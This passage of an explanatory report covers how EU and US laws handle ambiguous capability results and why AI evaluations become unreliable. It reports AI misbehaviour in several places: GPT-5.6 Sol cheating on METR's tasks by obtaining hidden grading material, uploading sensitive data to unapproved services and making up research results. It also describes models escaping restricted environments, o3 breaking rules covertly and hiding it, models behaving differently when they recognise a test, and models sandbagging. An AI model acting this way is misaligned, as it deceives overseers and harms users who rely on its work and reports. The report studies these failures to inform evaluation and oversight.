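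On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

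Virkkunen also described external testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. This goes further than the Act's text, since Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not mention external evaluators. The explicit duty to use them comes from the voluntary Code, which allows exceptions. If the Commission holds to her reading, a developer that has not signed the Code would need a good explanation for testing a leading model only in-house.

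The incidents have also raised a dispute about when the Act applies. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers think it does not cover these incidents. A Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, according to Punto Informatico, saying that it covers testing but no longer applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On this reading, a developer could break the Act while running the tests that its release decision depends on.

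Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings as early as December 2026, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. None of the known questions concerns a disputed capability score, so it is still unclear how the Commission would treat a developer that released a model on ambiguous evidence.

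### California's SB 53

California's main law on frontier models, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), uses training compute and revenue, rather than capability tests, to determine which developers it covers and which have heavier duties. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). This threshold is ten times the EU's. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

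Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The law does not specify which tests reveal these dangers or what score should cause concern.

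Information from a model does not count towards catastrophic risk if the public can already get it in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model). Anthropic defended Claude Fable 5 by saying that other models found the same software flaws, but that would not by itself fit this exclusion.

By the time a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third parties took part. It can publish these in a system card. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so, unless it had committed to using them in its own framework.

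SB 53 gives capability results legal force by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. It does not require them to delay a release because of a dangerous result. Only California's attorney general can sue over a violation, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. If a framework promises stronger safeguards above a threshold, the attorney general can enforce that promise when a result is clearly above it. If the result is unclear and the framework leaves the decision to company leaders, the attorney general would have to show that they broke their own procedure.

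The developer can also change the promise. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. A company could replace a strict rule for unclear results with a looser one, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and comply with SB 53 throughout.

The ban on materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk somewhat limits how a developer can describe an ambiguous result, though it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer would run little risk of violating the ban by writing "our tests did not settle whether the model has crossed the threshold." If it reported the same evidence as proof of safety, it would have to show that the claim was reasonable, which would be difficult if its own evaluators had warned against it.

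### Audits in California, New York and Illinois

California has since added a route for independent assessment through SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). A California Senate press release describes a voluntary framework, in effect from 1 January, under which the state will recognise "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models.

A California Assembly committee analysis, written before the bill's final passage, describes two kinds of audit. One checks compliance with state law, and the other assesses a model against an advanced safety standard. Only the second would necessarily go beyond existing duties, and its value would depend on whether the standard specifies how to handle an inconclusive test. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer with an unclear capability result would not have to seek either audit.

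The bill AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require people who audit AI systems to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report misconduct. These rules could make auditors' findings more trustworthy, but they don't depend on what a model can do.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it applies to large developers, defined by computing power and revenue, and requires them to publish their safety protocols. They must also report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, regardless of how the model scored in tests before release.

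Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits starting in 2028. Because the audits are due every year, a developer cannot postpone one by citing a low or disputed capability score. An audit may also come long after a model's release, when that model is no longer the company's most capable.

### Does the law rest on benchmarks?

Benchmark results usually do not determine who is covered. California and New York use computing power and revenue. The EU Act defines its top group by capability, but a presumption based on computing power usually decides which models belong to it. Benchmarks matter mainly when a provider contests that presumption or the Commission considers designating a model. The clearest case of measured capability determining coverage is the secret cyber threshold in the June US executive order, and that process is voluntary.

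SB 53 shows why lawmakers prefer triggers other than capability results. It requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. A capability test does poorly on the first criterion because developers cannot test a model before training it. This does not establish that compute and revenue are good substitutes for capability.

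Capability matters much more once the rules cover a developer. The Code requires tiers to be described in terms of capability and bases its exemptions on capability comparisons, and SB 53 requires developers to explain how they assess capability. But none of these texts sets a pass mark. In most cases, a developer with an ambiguous result must still meet its testing and reporting duties, but it decides what the result means for the release.

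| Law or code | Duty or decision | If the capability result is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Extra duties for models above 10^25 operations | The duties still apply unless the provider convinces the Commission that its model is an exception |
| EU AI Act | Designation of a model below 10^25 operations | The text gives no rule for unclear results, and the Commission weighs the Annex XIII criteria |
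| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | The duty still applies |
| EU Code of Practice | Decide whether the risk is acceptable before proceeding | The developer's judgement decides, with a safety margin and written reasons |
| EU Code of Practice | Use external evaluators | The duty still applies unless the developer judges the model similarly safe or safer, or cannot find evaluators |
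| EU Code of Practice | Secure the model unless a downloadable model is more capable | The text gives no rule for comparing the two models |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework, risk assessments and results | The duty still applies |
| California SB 53 | Follow the company's own framework | The duty still applies, but the framework may leave the decision to the developer's judgement |
| California SB 53 | Delay or restrict a release | The text is silent, so any such duty has to come from the company's framework |
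| California SB 53 | Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The duty still applies, with an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| California SB 813 | Seek an independent assessment | There is no duty, so the developer's judgement decides |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | Enrol as an AI auditor | The duty would still apply, since it falls on auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols and report incidents | The duty still applies |
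| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an annual audit from 2028 | The duty still applies |

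## Why could METR not say how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was?

On 26 June 2026 METR published three estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The lowest was about 11 hours and the highest was over 270. All three came from the same test runs and differed only in how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement, but it used other evidence to conclude that Sol was below OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement.

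### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times how long people take to complete its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. The professionals start each task with little background, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, rather than by someone who already knows the project.

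METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Length is a useful measure of difficulty because models often seemed to have the skill for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

The model then attempts the same tasks. METR picks a harness on a small practice set, runs the model six times on each task in the main set, and searches the runs for cheating with both software and human reviewers. Finally it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

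*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log2 *h* − log2 *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half.

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. For 80%, *b*(log2 *h* − log2 *t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If *b* is 0.6, the task is 2.3 doublings shorter than *h*, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which implies that *b* is about 0.4.

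A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since agents usually finish much faster. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

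### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because there were too few failures to set a firm upper limit on the estimate. David Rein of METR warned readers that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

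METR had tried to prevent this. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence intervals for the best models, but METR (2026) disclosed that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Errors in those estimates shift a strong model's horizon much more than a weak one's, because only strong models succeed about half the time on tasks that long.

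On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* noted that the result still added to a sense that AI was becoming more autonomous surprisingly fast. Readers could safely conclude that the model was very good at this kind of task, but not how far ahead of Opus 4.6 it was.

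So METR's instrument was already near its ceiling before Sol arrived. Sol added a different problem, which harder tasks alone would not have solved.

### Three estimates from one set of runs

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods not allowed in the task. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In some runs, for instance, Sol obtained hidden material that revealed what the scoring program checked for.

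| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed if it had played fair |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The dropped runs would have gone like the ones that remain |
| Score them as successes | over 270 hours | METR's summary gives none | Cheating takes as much skill as doing the task |

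The standard method is sensible for someone who wants to know how much legitimate work a model will deliver, but it is harder to defend as a measure of what Sol could do when it tried. A model may take a shortcut because it cannot complete the task honestly, or only because the shortcut is quicker. In the second case, the 11.3-hour estimate understates the model's ability, because it reflects the model's propensity to cheat as well as its capability. The estimate could also be too high, because METR counted any cheating it failed to detect as success.

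Scoring the runs as successes has the opposite fault. Finding a leaked answer to a task that takes a person two days may take only a few minutes and require a quite different skill. That skill could matter a lot to someone worried about models escaping restricted environments, but the length of the original task does not measure it.

Leaving out the disputed runs makes the estimate too high if Sol cheated mostly when it was stuck, because this removes failures and keeps successes. If Sol cheated at random, leaving them out would not bias the estimate. The exclusions also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, where it most needed evidence.

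The formula shows why long tasks provide so much of the information. The table below shows how often a model would succeed if its true horizon were each of Sol's three estimates, assuming a slope of 0.6.

| Length of task | Horizon of 11.3 hours | Horizon of 71 hours | Horizon of 270 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 hour | 89% | 98% | 99% |
| 16 hours | 43% | 78% | 92% |

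Success on a 15-minute task is nearly certain in every column, so even a hundred such tasks would barely separate the three. A few 16-hour tasks would separate them much better. Once the long tasks are gone, the curve has to be extended from short tasks that the model almost always completes, so a small change in the data moves the 50% point a long way. This is how the upper end of the interval reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

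The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, roughly the pace found in several recent analyses, the gap represents about 18 months of progress. At the faster pace METR measured for models since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, it represents more than 13 months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* places the low estimate about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The high estimate would have put Sol far ahead of every model then known.

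More runs would have narrowed each confidence interval but would not have reconciled the three estimates, because each interval covers only chance variation under one scoring rule, and the dispute was over which rule to use. Better tasks and clearer instructions might have helped more. METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, and in January it had removed or rewritten several tasks, partly because they were easy to exploit. But each such change makes new results harder to compare with earlier models' scores.

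The behaviour also appeared outside METR's tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI estimated in its system card that in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks taken from its employees, Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results.

### What METR concluded anyway

METR judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research and development, or that it met the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR based these judgments on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores from other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared with it. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says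 this did not change its conclusions.

Judged only against the other two estimates and the past trend, the highest estimate, 270 hours, is doubtful. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. If horizons doubled every four months, the best models would have reached about 24 hours by late June, or about 48 if progress were twice as fast. Sol would have needed four and a half doublings in four months to reach 270 hours, and nothing in METR's series since 2019 resembles that.

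However, the starting point is uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran up to 66 hours, and two doublings from there give 264 hours. A result of about 270 hours would be expected only if the February estimate was far too low by chance and progress then suddenly accelerated. That combination is improbable, but it can't be ruled out from past results.

Progress did speed up in at least one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that, by October 2026, the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR published this finding in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), more than four months after it had relied on the long-term trend to judge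 Sol. The finding shows that the trend can change between measurements, but it concerns another developer, and a doubling of speed is not enough to support the 270-hour figure.

The trend also depends on METR's test suite. When METR changed the suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with mostly the same models in both calculations. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited 71 quantitative results used as evidence of AI progress and traced 52 of them, or 73%, to METR's time-horizon programme. Costa chose the sample for a particular analysis, so the share is weak evidence about the whole literature. To the extent that "the trend" means METR's own chart, it cannot independently check a failed measurement from the same suite, though METR may also have had wider trends in mind, such as indices that combine many tests.

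A more fundamental objection to the fallback is that it could miss a sudden jump in capability. People test a model before release partly to find out whether it has departed from the trend, and the fallback assumes that it has not when the test fails. OpenAI's benchmark scores were the only part of the argument that concerned Sol itself, so they matter more than METR's brief mention suggests. METR's summary does not name the benchmarks. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and a model that cheats on one set of tests may cheat on others, although cheating would more likely inflate its scores than hide its strength.

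METR's conclusion was nevertheless probably right, mainly because the threshold was so far beyond the state of the art. A model could complete well-specified 270-hour software tasks half the time and still be unable to run a research programme alone, which also requires choosing the questions and judging vague results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports this conclusion with later data, estimating that even in October, agents succeeded on only 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The same reasoning would not have worked for a threshold near the state of the art, where the difference between 11 and 71 hours could have determined whether the model crossed it.

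METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring because Sol did it openly and OpenAI's monitoring caught and reported it. METR thought more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. However, Transformer notes that Apollo Research found Sol mentioned being tested much less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have recognised tests less often, or mentioned them less often when it did.

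### The November update

On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update covers public models and abilities that bear on AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

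According to figures from The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. These figures are second-hand and were given without uncertainty intervals, so they are best read as rough. METR's January figure for models since 2024 was 89 days, but the tasks have changed since then, so the difference cannot show whether progress has slowed.

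If a working week is 40 hours and Astra came out in early September, a doubling time of 3.6 months would put a model from late June at about 26 hours. This is an extrapolation, and Sol may have been above or below the trend. The figure lies between METR's lowest and middle estimates and is a tenth of the highest, which gives METR's June judgement some support in hindsight.

The longer tasks deal with the ceiling, because METR can again give strong models work that they fail and so put upper and lower bounds on their ability. METR probably has to rely more on estimated task lengths, though, because timing skilled people on tasks of several weeks is slow and expensive. Longer tasks also don't resolve how to score a run in which the model cheated, and neither press account describes how METR now scores such runs or gives a new figure for Sol. If cheating were as common in the new suite as it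 was in Sol's runs, the choice of scoring rule could again matter more than the length of the tasks.

METR also tested work that calls for judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. These findings are not fully consistent, though perhaps a design can just meet a minimum standard without being useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

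These additions address a long-standing weakness. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so developers can train models directly on the result. A suite made only of such tasks would overstate progress elsewhere. But human scoring brings back disagreements that automatic checks avoided, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

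### Naam's objection: the tasks are too clean

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the time-horizon chart misleads people even when METR measures it well. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares it with records of how AI performs on actual research tasks inside two companies. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from a general capability index were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one. He also argues that the gap is growing.

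METR concedes part of this. In its original paper on time horizons, it found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and in follow-up work it found that they do substantially worse when the whole result is judged instead of being checked by a program. It has also long said that its task lengths reflect how long newcomers to a project take. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster, which would account for much of a 33-fold gap but not all of it.

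His claim that the gap is widening depends on the success rate he picked. OpenAI reports that from March to October agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting METR's formula through those pairs of figures, with each group placed at its geometric midpoint, gives this:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
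| 50% horizon | about 51 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The time horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. At 80% success it hardly changed, as Naam says. The 80% figures are fragile because they extend a curve fitted to long tasks down to very short ones. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly coincidence, since his number includes an adjustment that this calculation leaves out. The pattern still makes sense, because agents now complete many long tasks that they used to fail but remain unreliable on short ones.

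The company records also have weaknesses. Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may give it harder ones as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down even as ability rises. Success also varies with the type of work. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. A single horizon for "real research" averages over differences as large as the ones Naam complains about.

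His objection applies most strongly to the question METR was trying to answer about Sol, because automating AI research means doing messy work reliably. A time horizon measured on clean tasks, whether 11 hours or 270, overstates how close a model is to doing that. The objection is weaker for cyber security, where attackers can make up for a low success rate by trying again and can see immediately whether an attack has worked, so the work is more like METR's automatically checked tasks than like office work.

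## In what other ways do test results lose their meaning?

METR could not interpret Sol's results because it had too few tasks that Sol would fail and because Sol cheated. Results also become hard to interpret when the tasks are faulty, when the score depends on the harness, when the model recognises the test, or when the test is too unlike the harm it stands in for. Some of these problems make a model look weaker than it is and others make it look stronger, so a developer needs to know which problem a test has before correcting for it.

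### Tests that no longer separate the best models

A test is saturated when the top models score too close to its ceiling to be told apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated, because a new kind of model might spread the scores out again.

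Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce:

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*1 − *s*5) / SE

Here *s*1 and *s*5 are the two scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. An *S* near 1 means that the gap cannot be distinguished from noise. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92%. When calculating the standard error, the study replaces the number of questions with its square root, here 20, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. This gives a standard error of about 7.8 points and an *S* of 0.86, which the study classes as high saturation.

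By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. That share depends heavily on the formula's use of the square root of the number of questions. If the formula used all 400 questions instead, the same three-point gap would give an *S* of about 0.05, which counts as low. When the researchers tried the full count on their data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to the ceiling, so five models that all scored about 30% would count as saturated too. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate than about how many have.

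Larger and newer benchmarks were less saturated, although the difference by age was modest. About 43% of those released in the past two years were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old, and age by itself did not have a statistically significant effect. When the researchers considered all the factors together, age and size were the most consistent predictors. Benchmarks written by experts also seemed to last longer. Neither open-ended answers nor private questions made a visible difference, but the sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to show that keeping questions private doesn't help.

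Most of these benchmarks test general knowledge, reasoning or coding, but safety tests have saturated as well. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated most of its automated tests for AI research ability, so they no longer helped to rule out that the model had reached the next threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The survey covers skills that the tests leave out, but its respondents worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model.

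Saturation can lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate a model's risk when deciding whether to release it. The developer may treat full marks as proof that the model has crossed a threshold, when the tasks were only easy stand-ins for the harmful act. Or it may conclude that a new model adds no risk because the model scores no higher than the last one, although the test had no room to show an improvement. Evaluators can suspect the second error if scores have levelled off on one test but are still rising on harder tests of the same skill.

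In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in government rules are especially vulnerable, because the tests often go stale faster than officials can update the lists. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most harmful when a test was already known to be flawed, since high scores then give false confidence that the question is settled. If the test was sound, saturation may mean that models have mastered the skill, which would be a clear and alarming result for a dangerous skill.

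### Faulty and leaked tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, and its fix must pass tests it cannot see. AI developers reported scores on the benchmark with most major releases, and OpenAI also used it to track progress in autonomous software work, which its Preparedness Framework covers.

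OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was a hidden test that required a detail the description never mentioned. One test required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

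These faults make models look weaker than they are. The audit found about 82 faulty problems. If all of them are unsolvable and the rest of the benchmark is sound, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Most of that model's failures could therefore have come from the benchmark, but a reader might have thought that models still failed about a fifth of ordinary programming work.

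Leaked solutions, by contrast, inflate scores. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required an option that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had already learned of the option from the software's release notes. OpenAI then found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best score over the previous six months. Nobody could tell from the total score how far the two errors cancelled out.

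OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and researchers put the share at 27.4%, and one by software engineers at 34.1%. Some tasks again had overly strict tests, but others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

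On these figures, between 66% and 73% of the tasks were sound. A model that solved all of them would still need to pass broken tasks worth 8 to 14 percentage points to reach 80.3%. Some passes must therefore have come from tests that checked too little, lucky guesses about unstated requirements, or memorized solutions. OpenAI had found some leakage in SWE-bench Pro, though less than in its predecessor.

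OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so its assessment of them needs an independent check. An outside audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the cases were unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June, and that OpenAI had no replacement to recommend this time.

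Expert authors and private questions do not prevent mistakes either. Mathematicians wrote and checked FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* put the share of faulty problems in the original release at 7%. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch repaired 135 and removed 12, which left 338.

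The correction raised every model's score but left the ranking much the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). The faulty version was therefore nearly as useful for choosing the best model for mathematics. But a capability threshold concerns how much a model can do, which the faulty version had understated for every model.

Leaks are harder to measure. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two groups. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those held back. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the held-back part of the main set has only 53 problems, so the 95% interval for the ten-point gap runs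 from about −5 to 25 points. The comparison could easily have missed a moderate leak, though it would have detected a massive one.

If strong models keep failing the same task, the task may be broken. If a model passes a task that careful readers think nobody could solve from the instructions, it may have seen the answer. Broken tasks can make a model look less capable than it is, which can lead a developer to release it with too few safeguards. Leaked answers can have the opposite effect and lead to unnecessary restrictions.

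### Dependence on the harness

GPT-6 Astra received two different scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. The test puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it has to discover, and people can solve all of them. "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing context, the material available to a model as it works.

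The score measures how efficiently a model completes the levels compared with people, so 62.7% does not mean that Astra failed more than a third of them. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test, but the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Both scores are accurate, but the lower one is fairer for comparing developers, while the higher one is closer to what a customer could get if the product includes OpenAI's features.

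A release decision about misuse should use the higher score, because an attacker will choose whatever setup works best. If ARC-AGI-3 were a safety test with a threshold at 80%, Astra would have scored well below it with the Standard harness and well above it with the other. The earlier GPT-4 Turbo hacking example involved a much weaker model and a weak original setup, but Astra's scores show that the problem persists with a leading model and a carefully built harness.

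Some evaluators test every model the same way so that they can compare the results. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the centre runs all models in one simple harness, with a command line and no special tools, rather than in the setups their developers build for them. The results are useful for following progress but are a poor basis for ruling out a capability, since a developer's own harness might get more out of the model. The centre also had to repair faults in the testing software during its first large runs.

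A specialized harness can also inflate a model's score. If its designers build in knowledge of the test, part of the score reflects their work, and the model may do much worse on a slightly different task. Evaluators can detect that a score depends on the harness only by running the same model in more than one. If the results all fall on the same side of the threshold, the difference between them matters little for the decision.

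### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters most for propensity evaluations, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. It can also spoil capability evaluations if the model responds by underperforming on purpose.

Models began to reason about being tested more often in 2025. That September, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. By 2026 such reasoning was common across the industry. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that speculated during evaluations that they might be in one.

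A model's speculation about whether it is being tested can change what it does. In experiments with OpenAI's o3, researchers edited the model's written reasoning and counted how often it then took covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they added such passages. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the results are good evidence that test-aware reasoning affected behaviour, at least in this model. Awareness made the test less informative, but the test still had some value, since o3 acted covertly in almost a fifth of cases even with the added passages.

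A rough calculation shows how this can distort a trend. Suppose a model acts covertly in 24% of runs where it does not think about testing and 13% of runs where it does. If the share of test-aware runs rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate of covert action falls from 23.8% to 21.7%, although the model's behaviour outside tests has not changed. If the model thought about testing in every run, the rate would fall to 13%. A developer comparing successive versions might attribute the drop to safety training.

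Evaluators usually detect test awareness by reading a model's reasoning, which misses any awareness the model doesn't put into words. Anthropic looked for signs of awareness inside Claude Mythos Preview and found them at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. With a newer technique that translates internal activity into text, it found signs in 16% of cases in which the model had never mentioned a test. These techniques can misread a model, and Apollo's summary does not give an error rate for them. Still, the gap is large, so a fall in stated awareness, such as the one Apollo found between GPT-5.5 and Sol, is weak evidence that awareness itself has fallen.

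Apollo Research also reports that older models, including o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could deliberately underperform on capability tests. Those results show that models can sandbag, but not how often they do so in ordinary pre-release tests. Apollo recommends that evaluators assume models are always aware of being tested, and that this awareness materially affects any test run without access to a model's internals. This is a sensible precaution, though Apollo has an interest in recommending it because it tests models for deception and wants more access. In the o3 experiments the effect was about 6 to 11 points, which would be enough to change some conclusions but not others.

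The error nearly always makes a model look safer to release than it is. A model is unlikely to behave worse because it suspects a test, and none of the findings above shows a model doing so.

### A biology trial that was out of date on publication

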